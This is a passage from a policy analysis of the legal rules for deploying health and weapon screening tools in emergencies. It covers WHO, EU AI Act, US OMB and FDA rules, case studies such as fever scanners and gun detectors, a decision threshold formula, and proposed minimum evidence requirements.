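Article 43 covers measures that go beyond WHO recommendations. These measures must protect health at least as well as the recommendations would, and must not restrict traffic or intrude on people more than reasonably available alternatives that would give the appropriate level of protection. Governments must base their decisions on scientific principles, any specific WHO guidance, and the available scientific evidence of a risk to human health. If that evidence is insufficient, they may rely on any available information, including from the WHO.

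The evidence clause concerns the danger of the disease, which is often easy to show. A measure's effect on that danger matters only when the measure is compared with WHO advice and with the alternatives, and the government imposing the measure makes that comparison itself.

If a measure interferes significantly with international traffic, the government must also tell the WHO within 48 hours and give its health rationale and the scientific information behind it. Significant interference generally means refusing travellers entry or departure, or delaying them for more than 24 hours. The government must review any measure under Article 43 within three months. An entry ban like the one the United States imposed in May 2026 would trigger the duty to notify in any country bound by the Regulations. A thermal scan would not trigger it, because it takes only seconds.

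Enforcement is weak, and the Regulations contain no penalties. The WHO can ask a country to reconsider, and an affected country can request consultations. Disputes go to negotiation or to the WHO's director-general, and to arbitration only if both countries have accepted it. Many countries restrict travel against WHO advice, as they did during the West African Ebola epidemic.

### The EU AI Act at the border

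The EU's AI Act places most of its duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists high-risk uses, and point 7 includes AI that public authorities use to assess "a health risk" posed by a person who is entering or has entered an EU country. The European Commission's *Migration, asylum and border control management* gives the example of a system that uses biometric readings and recent travel history to flag a traveller as an infectious disease risk.

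AI that flags a whole flight as risky is outside this category if everyone on board is then treated the same. This exception favours testing every passenger on a flagged flight, which has one advantage: nobody on that flight is cleared without a test. Infected people on other flights may still get through.

A simple thermal camera may not count as AI under the Act, which covers systems that infer from their input how to generate an output. A camera that sounds an alarm above a fixed temperature probably does not do this. Cameras that use machine learning only to find the face are a less clear case.

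Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, use suitable data, keep technical documentation and logs, and make human oversight possible. The provider must also test the system before sale, achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and state that level in the instructions. The Act sets no minimum sensitivity or specificity. Providers register their systems in an EU database, and public authorities assess the effect on fundamental rights before use, according to a commentary published with *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*.

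Each system must be assessed against these requirements before sale. Providers of health-risk systems used at the border do this assessment themselves. Among the uses in Annex III, the Act currently involves outside assessors only for biometric systems, such as facial recognition, according to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026.

The EU AI Act's *Article 46* allows a system into use before this assessment is complete. The European Commission's *Recital 130* gives the reason, which is that rapid access to new technology may be crucial to people's health and safety. The procedure is:

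1. Someone submits a justified request to the national market surveillance authority, the body that polices AI products in that country.
2. The authority may agree for exceptional reasons, such as public security or the protection of life and health, and only if it concludes that the system already meets the high-risk requirements.
3. It informs the Commission and the other member states, which have 15 calendar days to object. If nobody objects, the authorisation counts as justified.
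4. If somebody objects, the Commission consults the country concerned and decides. The authority must withdraw an authorisation that the Commission finds unjustified.

The permission lasts for a limited period while the assessment goes ahead, but Article 46 gives no maximum.

Unlike the American "may be effective" standard, Article 46 relaxes the timing of the assessment but leaves the technical requirements in place. The provider of a border health system normally assesses its own product, but in an emergency a public authority has to conclude that the product complies. A company with its paperwork ready would therefore have little reason to use the exception.

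In an urgent case, police and civil protection authorities can start using a system without permission, as long as they request it during or after use without undue delay. If permission is refused, they must stop at once and discard all the results. Discarding the results protects the people screened, but it would also destroy records that could show how well the tool had worked.

The EU postponed the high-risk duties in 2026 because technical standards were late and national authorities were slow to prepare. Article 46 did not change.

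| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the Act, including Article 46 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for uses listed in Annex III, including border health checks |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in products such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for public authorities' older high-risk systems to comply |

The exception thus came into force 16 months before the duties it relaxes. Older systems have a long grace period. If a provider lawfully sells one unit of a model before the duties begin, it can keep selling that model afterwards unless the design changes significantly. A border agency that installed a health-risk detector in early 2027 would have until August 2030 to comply. The official COVID-19 emergency in the United States lasted a little over three years, so a pandemic of that length could begin and end before the agency had to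 comply.

A detector that is also a medical device follows the medical device rules, which have their own emergency exception.

### AI in US federal agencies

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set the current rules for federal agencies in its memorandum of 3 April 2025, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. The rules apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety. OMB presumes that several kinds of screening are high-impact, including weapon detection in law enforcement, security at government buildings, patient diagnosis, and risk assessments of foreign nationals seeking to enter the country.

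Before using such a system, an agency must test it in a way that reflects expected real-world results and complete a written impact assessment that compares the expected benefit with the agency's existing process, describes the data, and estimates the costs. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and a named official signs to accept the risk. The agency continues to monitor the system after launch, and people affected should be able to get a human review and, where appropriate, appeal.

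An agency without access to a vendor's model can send the vendor test data and collect the results. This is practical, but it means the vendor tests its own system. Elsewhere, the memorandum advises agencies to check that vendors have not trained their systems on the test data.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they follow these practices, and must safely stop using any high-impact system that does not comply. There are two ways round the requirements:

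- The agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing after concluding that complying with it would, on balance, leave people less safe or their rights less protected, or that it would be "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, normally publish a summary, and renew it every year. Nothing limits the number of renewals.
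- Pilots are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies them. People should be able to opt in or out "when possible".

The waiver has no separate test for emergencies, but an official in a hurry could easily describe testing as an impediment to critical operations. The official who decides whether to grant a waiver works for the agency that wants the tool, whereas the FDA does not sell the products it authorises. Publication is the main safeguard, but agencies can withhold summaries where law or government policy requires it.

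The pilot exemption does not limit how long a trial can last or how many people it can cover. An agency could also make a trial compulsory, as Singapore's border authority did in 2003, by arguing that opting out was not possible.

The memorandum excludes national security systems, and its high-impact rules do not apply to the intelligence agencies. It also excludes software that follows only rules written by people. TSA's explosives portals would probably have been exempt for that reason, so the agency's own rule on operational testing remains important.

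### The four standards compared

| | US emergency authorisation | Article 43 | EU AI Act, Article 46 | OMB memorandum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | Medical products | Measures on international traffic that go beyond WHO advice | High-risk AI not yet assessed | High-impact AI used by federal agencies |
| Who decides | FDA | The country imposing the measure | National market surveillance authority; the Commission if there is an objection | The agency; its chief AI officer for waivers |
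| What they must conclude | Product "may be effective", benefits outweigh risks, no approved alternative | Measure protects at least as well as WHO advice and is no more restrictive than reasonable alternatives | Exceptional reasons exist and the system meets the high-risk requirements | Tests and impact assessment support use, or a requirement would raise risk or impede critical operations |
| Minimum accuracy in the rule | None | None | None | None |
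| How permission ends | Declaration ends or FDA revokes | Country withdraws the measure; review within three months | Assessment is completed or the authority withdraws permission | Agency stops non-compliant use or the waiver lapses |

It is defensible for the law to set no minimum accuracy, since one figure could not suit both a school and an Ebola ward. Regulators can set figures for a particular product, as the FDA did for antibody tests in May 2020. Who checks the evidence matters more to the public, and only the FDA's process regularly submits a seller's data to an outside regulator before use.

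### What no rule covers

None of the four sets of rules covers a gun detector in an American public school. The detector is not a medical product, pupils are not international travellers, the EU's rules do not apply, and a school district is not a federal agency. The EU's rules would probably make little difference even to a school in Europe, because none of the eight areas in Annex III mentions weapon detection. A mall that buys the same detector is also outside all four sets of rules. The International Health Regulations did not cover the fever scanners at Naha that checked passengers on domestic flights.

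For these buyers, the main legal protection comes after the sale. The FTC can act against deceptive advertising, as it did against Evolv, and people harmed can sue. If a company promises nothing specific about detection rates, the FTC has little to act on, and the company may never have to produce test results. State and local rules can require more, but they vary, and a district may have no legal duty to review accuracy data before it signs a contract.

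Sellers also have some control over which rules apply, because both American device law and the EU AI Act classify a product largely by the purpose its seller states. A thermal camera needs FDA clearance if it is sold to find fevers, but not if it is sold to find overheating machinery. An infection scanner like EDE would almost certainly need the FDA's permission in an American mall, because its maker claimed it detected a virus. If a company dropped that claim and sold a similar device as a general "wellness" check, the FDA would first have to establish what the device was really for.

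Device law also mainly regulates the seller. The FDA's camera waiver, for example, did not require the Fayette County school board to confirm that its cameras met the conditions.

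## What the cases share and how much evidence to require

Seven of the deployments described so far put a screening tool into public use with little evidence. The table lists them roughly in order of launch.

| Tool | Proxy signal | Best evidence before launch | Who produced it | What stayed unmeasured | What ended the use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airport fever scanners, from 2003 | Skin temperature | Singapore's trial on seven patients with high fever, then checks on selected flights | The government agency that developed the scanner | Infected travellers let through | Nothing; Uganda installed more in 2026 |
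| Explosives portals, from 2005 | Traces of explosive on body and clothing | Airport trials of earlier models, laboratory tests of later ones | TSA, the buyer | Reliability of the final models in an airport | Breakdowns |
| Fever cameras in Fayette County schools, 2020 | Skin temperature | Specifications for a camera with a blackbody | Hikvision, the manufacturer | Fevers caught and missed | Concerns about data security |
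| Tiger Tech armband, 2021 | Features of the pulse wave | Two studies with 76 infected people in all | Tiger Tech, in its application | Accuracy in daily use; no follow-up results are public | Authorisation expires on 26 December 2026 |
| EDE scanner, 2021 | Electromagnetic waves from the body | Company test on 21,342 people; local validation on 1,093 samples | The company; a public hospital operator and a laboratory | Infected people let through | The easing of COVID-19 rules in 2022 |
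| Evolv Express gates | Size, shape and composition of metal objects | Stadium test that missed 42% of knives | A university centre, with Evolv's alleged involvement | Weapons missed in daily use | The subway pilot ran its 30 days; some schools gained a right to cancel |
| Omnilert Gun Detect, from 2023 | Shapes that look like a gun on camera | No published outside test of accuracy | – | Guns missed | Nothing; a lawsuit seeks to stop it in Baltimore County |

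Only the portals were withdrawn for working badly, and their fault was hard to overlook. Operators notice the same day when a portal breaks down, but a scanner that misses an infected traveller appears to be working normally.

The best evidence nearly always came from the organisation that built, sold or was about to buy the tool. The clearest exception is the local validation of EDE, which also produced a much worse figure than the company's own test. TSA and Abu Dhabi's health department both launched their tools despite bad results. TSA had checked only some of its own requirements, and the health department appears to have set no pass mark.

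The cases also differ in ways that affect how much evidence to require. A programme can find infections a tool missed by giving PCR tests to some of the people the tool cleared. Police cannot search every rider a weapon-detecting gate lets through, so the gate needs staged tests. But unlike many infected travellers, someone carrying a gun knows they have it and can look for an entrance without a gate, so a good result in a staged test may overstate how well the gate works against a determined attacker.

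The cases differ most in what happens after a flag. A PCR test or a look inside a bag settles most false alarms with little trouble, while at Kenwood High School a false alarm ended with officers pointing guns at a teenager. A second check can make a weak first one tolerable, but only if the two go wrong for different reasons. Omnilert's reviewers looked at the same image as the software, so both checks could go wrong for the same reason. The order and cost of the checks matter too. *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, a 2025 paper on combining medical tests, concludes that the best sequence depends on how common the disease is and how the benefits of treatment compare with its costs, and that the most informative test may not be the best choice once its cost is included.

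### When a flag is worth acting on

Doctors have a formal way to decide whether a suspicion is strong enough to act on. *The threshold model revisited* describes the classic version, by Pauker and Kassirer, which finds the probability of disease at which treating and not treating a patient are equally good. The same reasoning applies to a screening gate. Let *p* be the base rate of the target condition, *B* the benefit of stopping someone who has it, *C* the cost of stopping someone who doesn't, and *k* the running cost per person screened.

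1. For each person screened, the chance of a true stop is *p* × sensitivity, and each true stop is worth *B*.
2. The chance of a false stop is (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity), and each false stop costs *C*.
3. Everyone screened costs *k*, flagged or not.

Screening is worthwhile if the first amount exceeds the other two together:

*p* × sensitivity × *B* > (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity) × *C* + *k*

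If the running cost is negligible, dividing both sides by *p* × (1 − specificity) × *B* gives

sensitivity / (1 − specificity) > (*C* / *B*) × (1 − *p*) / *p*

The left side is the likelihood ratio. In *Decision curve analysis revisited*, Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011) state the rule for a single patient, which is that a doctor should treat if the expected profit exceeds the expected loss. They credit the underlying measure of a method's usefulness to the American philosopher Peirce.

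Suppose that 1 traveller in 10,000 is infected and that finding one of them is worth 1,000 false stops. The tool then needs a likelihood ratio of 9,999 ÷ 1,000, or about 10. The fever scanner in the opening example has a ratio of about 6, and EDE has a ratio of 5.5 on the local figures, so both fail. The armband has a ratio of 18 and passes. If only 1 traveller in 100,000 is infected, the required ratio is about 100 and all three fail.

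*Extensions to decision curve analysis* (Vickers, Cronin and colleagues, 2008) expresses the trade-off as a probability. A man who would accept a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20% is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. By the same logic, an airport willing to stop 1,000 uninfected travellers to catch one infected traveller should accept a tool if at least 1 in 1,001 of the people it flags is infected.

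They also compare each test with treating nobody and treating everybody. For a screening tool, treating everybody means sending everyone for the follow-up check. This is better than using the tool when even the people it clears are worth stopping, which happens when *p* × (1 − sensitivity) × *B* exceeds (1 − *p*) × specificity × *C*. Each tool is therefore useful only within a range of base rates. The table gives that range, assuming that one true stop is worth 1,000 false ones and ignoring running costs.

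| Tool and source of the figures | Likelihood ratio | Better than no screening above | Worse than stopping everyone above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fever scanner, opening example | 5.8 | 1 in 5,800 | 1 in 600 |
| EDE, local validation | 5.5 | 1 in 5,500 | 1 in 79 |
| EDE, company's data | 51 | 1 in 51,000 | 1 in 35 |
| Armband, hospital study | 18 | 1 in 18,000 | 1 in 16 |

The fever scanner is worth using only in a narrow range, when between 1 in 5,800 and 1 in 600 people are infected. Below that range, the false stops outweigh the catches. Above it, the scanner misses so many people that testing everybody would be better, if there were enough tests. For EDE, the decision at 1 in 10,000 depends entirely on whose data the officials believe. The armband's result is fairly reliable. Even if its sensitivity were only 59%, the lowest value compatible with the school study, the hospital's false alarm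 rate would give a ratio of 10.7.

These ratios apply to particular alarm settings, which operators can change. *Deciding on Interferon-Free Treatment for Chronic Hepatitis C* uses the right-hand side of the formula to choose a cut-off for a liver scan, and the same method works for the fever scanner. On the bell-curve model used earlier for Naha, when 1 traveller in 10,000 is infected, the best setting would flag 0.8% of healthy travellers instead of 7.7%. Out of 100,000 travellers, it would catch two or three of the ten carriers and wrongly stop about 760 people. If each false stop counts as a loss of 1, the net result improves from a loss of about 3,200 to a gain of about 1,600.

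That gain is small and probably overestimated. If 500 of the travellers had ordinary fevers, it would fall by about 230, and bell curves are least reliable at extreme settings. Running the screening could easily use up the rest. If a false stop takes ten minutes, the whole gain disappears once screening takes about ten seconds of anyone's time per traveller.

The burden of routine use matters less for the armband because a false stop is more disruptive. According to MedTech Dive, a red light could mean refusing someone entry and requiring them to take a test and quarantine until the result. If that person loses a day, the armband's margin at 1 in 10,000 is equivalent to about an hour per person screened, compared with the three to five minutes it takes to wear it.

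The figure of 1,000 is a value judgement. Rousson and Zumbrunn note that such ratios are subjective and vary between doctors and between patients. In a clinic, the same patient usually bears the harm of a missed disease and of unnecessary treatment, whereas a person wrongly turned away from a shopping mall is harmed to protect others. Officials can leave that harm out of the calculation. The review of EDE by Abu Dhabi's Department of Health listed "No direct contact with people so there is no harm" as an advantage, although its own validation implied turning away one healthy visitor in six. With *C* at zero, the required ratio is also zero, and any device that sometimes flags an infected person passes.

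For weapon detectors, the formula is more useful for calculating how much a buyer must value a true stop. At the subway pilot's false alarm rate, with one person in 180,000 armed, even a gate that never missed a gun would be worthwhile only if finding one gun justified at least 7,700 false stops. That may be reasonable if a false stop is a glance into a bag, but much less so if it involves armed police.

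The formula also leaves out false reassurance among people the tool clears. It counts a true stop as a benefit only if the infection or weapon would otherwise have been missed.

### Arguments about how strict to be

In the first weeks of an emergency, the sensitivity and specificity in the formula are often guesses. How accurate those guesses must be is partly a moral question, as the philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). No evidence completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough, which depends on how serious a mistake would be. Rudner would want more confidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

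The choice of confidence level is one such decision. The lower limit of 59% for Singapore's first scanner, assuming it caught all seven patients, uses the usual 95% level. At an 80% level, the limit would be 72%. An official who is most worried about missing a case should plan for 59% or worse, while one who has other checks in place could reasonably use 72%.

One objection is that scientists should report how strong the evidence is and leave the decision to those who use it. Rudner replied that reporting a probability means accepting the hypothesis that the probability has that value. Douglas's *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, which attributes a version of the objection to the philosophers Richard Jeffrey and Ernan McMullin, answers that scientists make choices inside a study that decision-makers never see, such as how to classify doubtful data. In animal studies of dioxin, a stricter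 standard of statistical significance produces fewer false positives but more false negatives, and only a better or larger study reduces both.

For example, an official who read in the EDE review only that the local validation "confirms similar accuracy" would have unknowingly accepted the reviewers' judgement that the difference between wrongly stopping 2% and 17% of healthy people did not matter.

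High stakes do not always call for more proof, although Rudner's argument is often taken to mean that they do. Rejecting a tool that works is also a mistake, and in an epidemic it can be more serious than accepting one that doesn't. In *Face masks for the public during the covid-19 crisis* (April 2020), Greenhalgh, Schmid and colleagues argued that governments should encourage masks despite weak trial evidence, because the public had little to lose and possibly much to gain. One review had pooled trials of masks against influenza and estimated a 22% reduction in infections, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a 49% reduction to a 20% increase.

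Critics led by Graham Martin replied that the precautionary principle normally advises caution about new measures whose harms are uncertain. Greenhalgh (2020) answered in *Face coverings for the public* that the principle applies equally when serious harm is already happening and a measure may reduce it. Others raised possible side effects, as Lazzarino, Steptoe and colleagues (2020) did in *Covid-19*, a letter to the journal that had published the original article.

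The argument for masks carries over only partly to screening tools. A mask can be uncomfortable, but it can't wrongly flag anyone as dangerous, so even a modest effect may justify it. Precaution reasonably supports a tool whose flags lead to a quick thermometer check, but it gives much less support to one that bars people from shops or summons the police. Greenhalgh and colleagues also wanted researchers to test urgently whether the public would wear masks properly and whether manufacturers could overcome the shortage. Greenhalgh later called experiments on mass public health measures "usually impractical". That is often true, but within a year researchers had randomly assigned 201 English schools to daily testing or isolation.

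Waiting for a test has a cost, which a simple model can weigh against the value of the result. Suppose an emergency lasts 52 weeks, a test takes four, and a new tool has an even chance of working. If it works, it does five units of good a week, and if it doesn't, it does one unit of harm. The expected results are:

- Launch at once and never test: 104 units.
- Test first, then launch only if the tool works: 120 units.
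- Launch at once, test during use, and remove the tool if it fails: 128 units.

An official who compared only the first option with doing nothing would launch, since 104 is better than zero. Vickers and colleagues describe an argument for deciding this way, by picking the option most likely to turn out best, whether the confidence in it is 51% or 99%. They accept that doctors may want more certainty before changing an established practice, and that confidence intervals can help show whether more research would be worthwhile. In the example, more research is clearly worthwhile, because either kind of test beats launching without one.

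The third option is best only if officials remove failing tools at least two-thirds of the time. Below that rate, testing first is better. The cases suggest that removal is much rarer. Of the seven tools in the table, officials removed only the portals for poor performance, although the FDA reversed its policy on antibody tests within seven weeks. Removal is harder when nothing is measured that would reveal a failure. Contracts also make it harder, and Baltimore County's with Omnilert runs until 2027.

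The seven cases are a poor sample of all screening tools because they drew attention partly for their problems. The model also treats every week as equally valuable, but stopping an infection early in a growing epidemic can prevent many later ones. This strengthens the case for launching a tool while it is being tested, and for measures that make its removal more likely.

### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

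A dispute about regulating AI raises a similar question. In 2024 Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, which argued that policymakers should require a high standard of evidence about a risk before adopting highly committal rules to address it. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, replied that setting the bar too high makes the evidence harder to get. They noted that companies disclose selectively, some harms are difficult to measure, and the tobacco industry once used calls for more research to delay regulation. They also pointed out that five of the 17 researchers had industry ties that the article did not disclose. A general note was later added to the article saying that several of its authors had unlisted affiliations.

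Casper and colleagues' main argument distinguishes substantive rules, which limit what developers may do, from process rules, which govern how they do it, for example by requiring them to register a system, let outsiders assess it or report incidents. Poor understanding of a risk can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce the missing evidence. The two sides disagree less than the dispute suggests. According to Casper and colleagues, the 2024 article also called for a registry, evaluations, incident reporting and monitoring, but didn't specify a role for regulators.

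The question for screening tools is whether a tool works well enough to use, while the AI dispute is about whether a risk is real enough to regulate. A person can consistently want little proof before regulating AI and a lot before installing a scanner at a school door. Commercial incentives also differ, since a company facing regulation gains when officials demand more evidence, while a company selling fever cameras in April 2020 gained when they demanded less.

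The distinction between the two kinds of rule is still useful. Registration and notification are process rules. The FDA kept a process rule for antibody tests but not for fever cameras, which is part of the reason it corrected its policy on the tests much faster.

Answering objections to the process rules they propose, Casper and colleagues say that these rules usually burden developers much less than substantive rules do, and that if the information later leads to stricter regulation, this will be because it persuaded policymakers. The first reply does not always hold in emergencies, when the delay to a useful product matters more than the kind of rule that causes it. FDA clearance is arguably a process rule too, and waiting about 130 days for it in the spring of 2020 would have been a heavy burden, while filling in a registration form would not.

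### Five minimum requirements

The arguments above favour requiring more proof when a false stop does more harm and when a tool would be harder to remove. The following five requirements are a reasonable minimum for a tool whose flags can keep people out of a building, confine them to their homes or bring armed police. If a flag leads only to a thermometer reading, officials could launch the tool before finishing the first two requirements and complete them while it is in use.

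Before launch, someone with no stake in the sale should run a blinded test of the tool on people whose true status its operators don't know. The buyer should set the pass mark before the test, using the threshold formula and the expected base rate.

Requiring a ratio of 10 would have changed the decision on EDE, because officials already had local figures that fell below it. The test can be small. With 40 uninfected volunteers, three or more false alarms would occur about 98% of the time at the local false-alarm rate but only about 4% of the time at the company's. Measuring sensitivity takes more people because it requires infected ones. At a clinic like Singapore's screening centre, where about 16% of patients tested positive, 600 visitors would include about 100 infected people. For a gun detector, 72 staged passes without a miss would show a sensitivity of at least 95%.

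The main objection is that no trusted test for a new virus may exist in its first weeks. Outsiders can then test only the proxy signal, as IPVM did when it found that fever cameras reported high temperatures as nearly normal. Such tests would have protected school boards from bad cameras, but would not have shown how weakly fever is linked to infection.

TSA could have put its final portals in a few airports before buying 207. Ten machines running 16 hours a day for 30 days would have accumulated 4,800 hours. At the failure rate General Electric's portals later showed, they would have had eight or nine critical failures, compared with about three at the required rate. A small first site also tests the staff and procedures. In Baltimore County, starting with one or two schools and staging some alerts for reviewers to cancel could have revealed that principals might pass cancelled alerts to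 the police.

During the trial, every other site goes without the tool, which is a serious objection if the tool works and the emergency is growing. Results from one site may also not hold at another, as the armband's different false alarm rates in a hospital and a school suggest. A trial can turn into a roll-out, as one did at Singapore's land checkpoints in 2003, so the requirement should set the number of people covered and the end date in advance.

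PCR tests on a random sample of 500 people with green results at the doors of Abu Dhabi's malls could have provided the evidence that routine scanning did not. If 1% of visitors were infected and EDE were useless, the sample would include about five infections. If EDE worked as well as it did in the local validation, the sample would probably include one or none. People who agree to be tested may differ from those who refuse, so the result would be approximate, but that difference would hardly explain a fivefold gap.

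Testing people who passed screening becomes too expensive when infection is very rare. At Naha, where the known infections amounted to about 1 in 24,000 passengers, staff would have had to test tens of thousands of people to find a single missed case. Matching screening records with later test results is cheaper, and researchers in Okinawa used it to estimate what the scanners had missed. However, it raises privacy concerns because someone must be able to link a screening record to a patient. In its 2021 letter on the armband, the FDA compromised by telling organisations to record the names of employees and students but not of visitors.

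**Published results.** Published results need to include at least four counts (infected people flagged, infected people cleared, uninfected people flagged and uninfected people cleared), along with the alarm setting, the number of inconclusive results and who paid for the test. The public figures for EDE show why percentages alone are inadequate. The official announcement, Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Department of Health*, gave a sensitivity of 90.3% and mentioned more than 20,000 people, while the department's review gave a sensitivity of 93.5% for 1,093 samples. Both gave the same specificity. The counts would have shown whether these were two studies or one misreported study.

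Publishing results costs almost nothing, although sellers with poor results would lose business. Secrecy can also let rumours spread. For example, al-bab reported rumours that EDE's electromagnetic waves were a cover story for a device that took people's temperature and used facial recognition to check their vaccination records. Officials denied that the system identified anyone, but they had published no data that could have dispelled the rumours. Full details of a weapon detector's performance would help an attacker, so publishing its overall detection rates for guns and for knives would be enough. With those rates, the schools that bought Evolv's gates would have known that the gates missed knives.

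Permission, or the contract, should **expire** after a fixed period unless the operator has delivered the required data and somebody decides to renew it. This would have had the largest effect on the FDA's fever camera waiver. Officials rarely remove tools, and an expiry date addresses that directly because keeping a failed tool would require a decision.

Six months is a sensible first period, and it matches the first deadline in the FDA's plan for the armband. By then, Tiger Tech had to submit results for at least 30 red lights and 100 green ones. At a 1% infection rate among the people screened, 30 red lights would include four or five infected people if the armband performed as it had in the hospital, and probably none if it were useless. The 100 green lights would be much less informative, since even a useless armband would clear only about one infected person among them. Estimating sensitivity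 would have to wait for the later deadlines.

A tool that works could lapse mid-wave because its data arrived late, and manufacturers may invest less in a product with only six months of certain sales. A short extension for missing paperwork would deal with the first problem. Routine renewal is a bigger threat, because the White House's rules let agencies renew a waiver every year without limit, and an expiry date changes little if renewal takes only a signature. Renewal would have to depend on the data, and an official outside the agency or company using the tool should decide.

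Most legal rules on emergency use don't cover schools and shopping malls, but these buyers can put all five requirements into a contract without waiting for legislation, and hold back part of the price until the test results arrive. A small district has little bargaining power with a national supplier, so districts would do better to negotiate as a group or through their state and share the cost of the tests.
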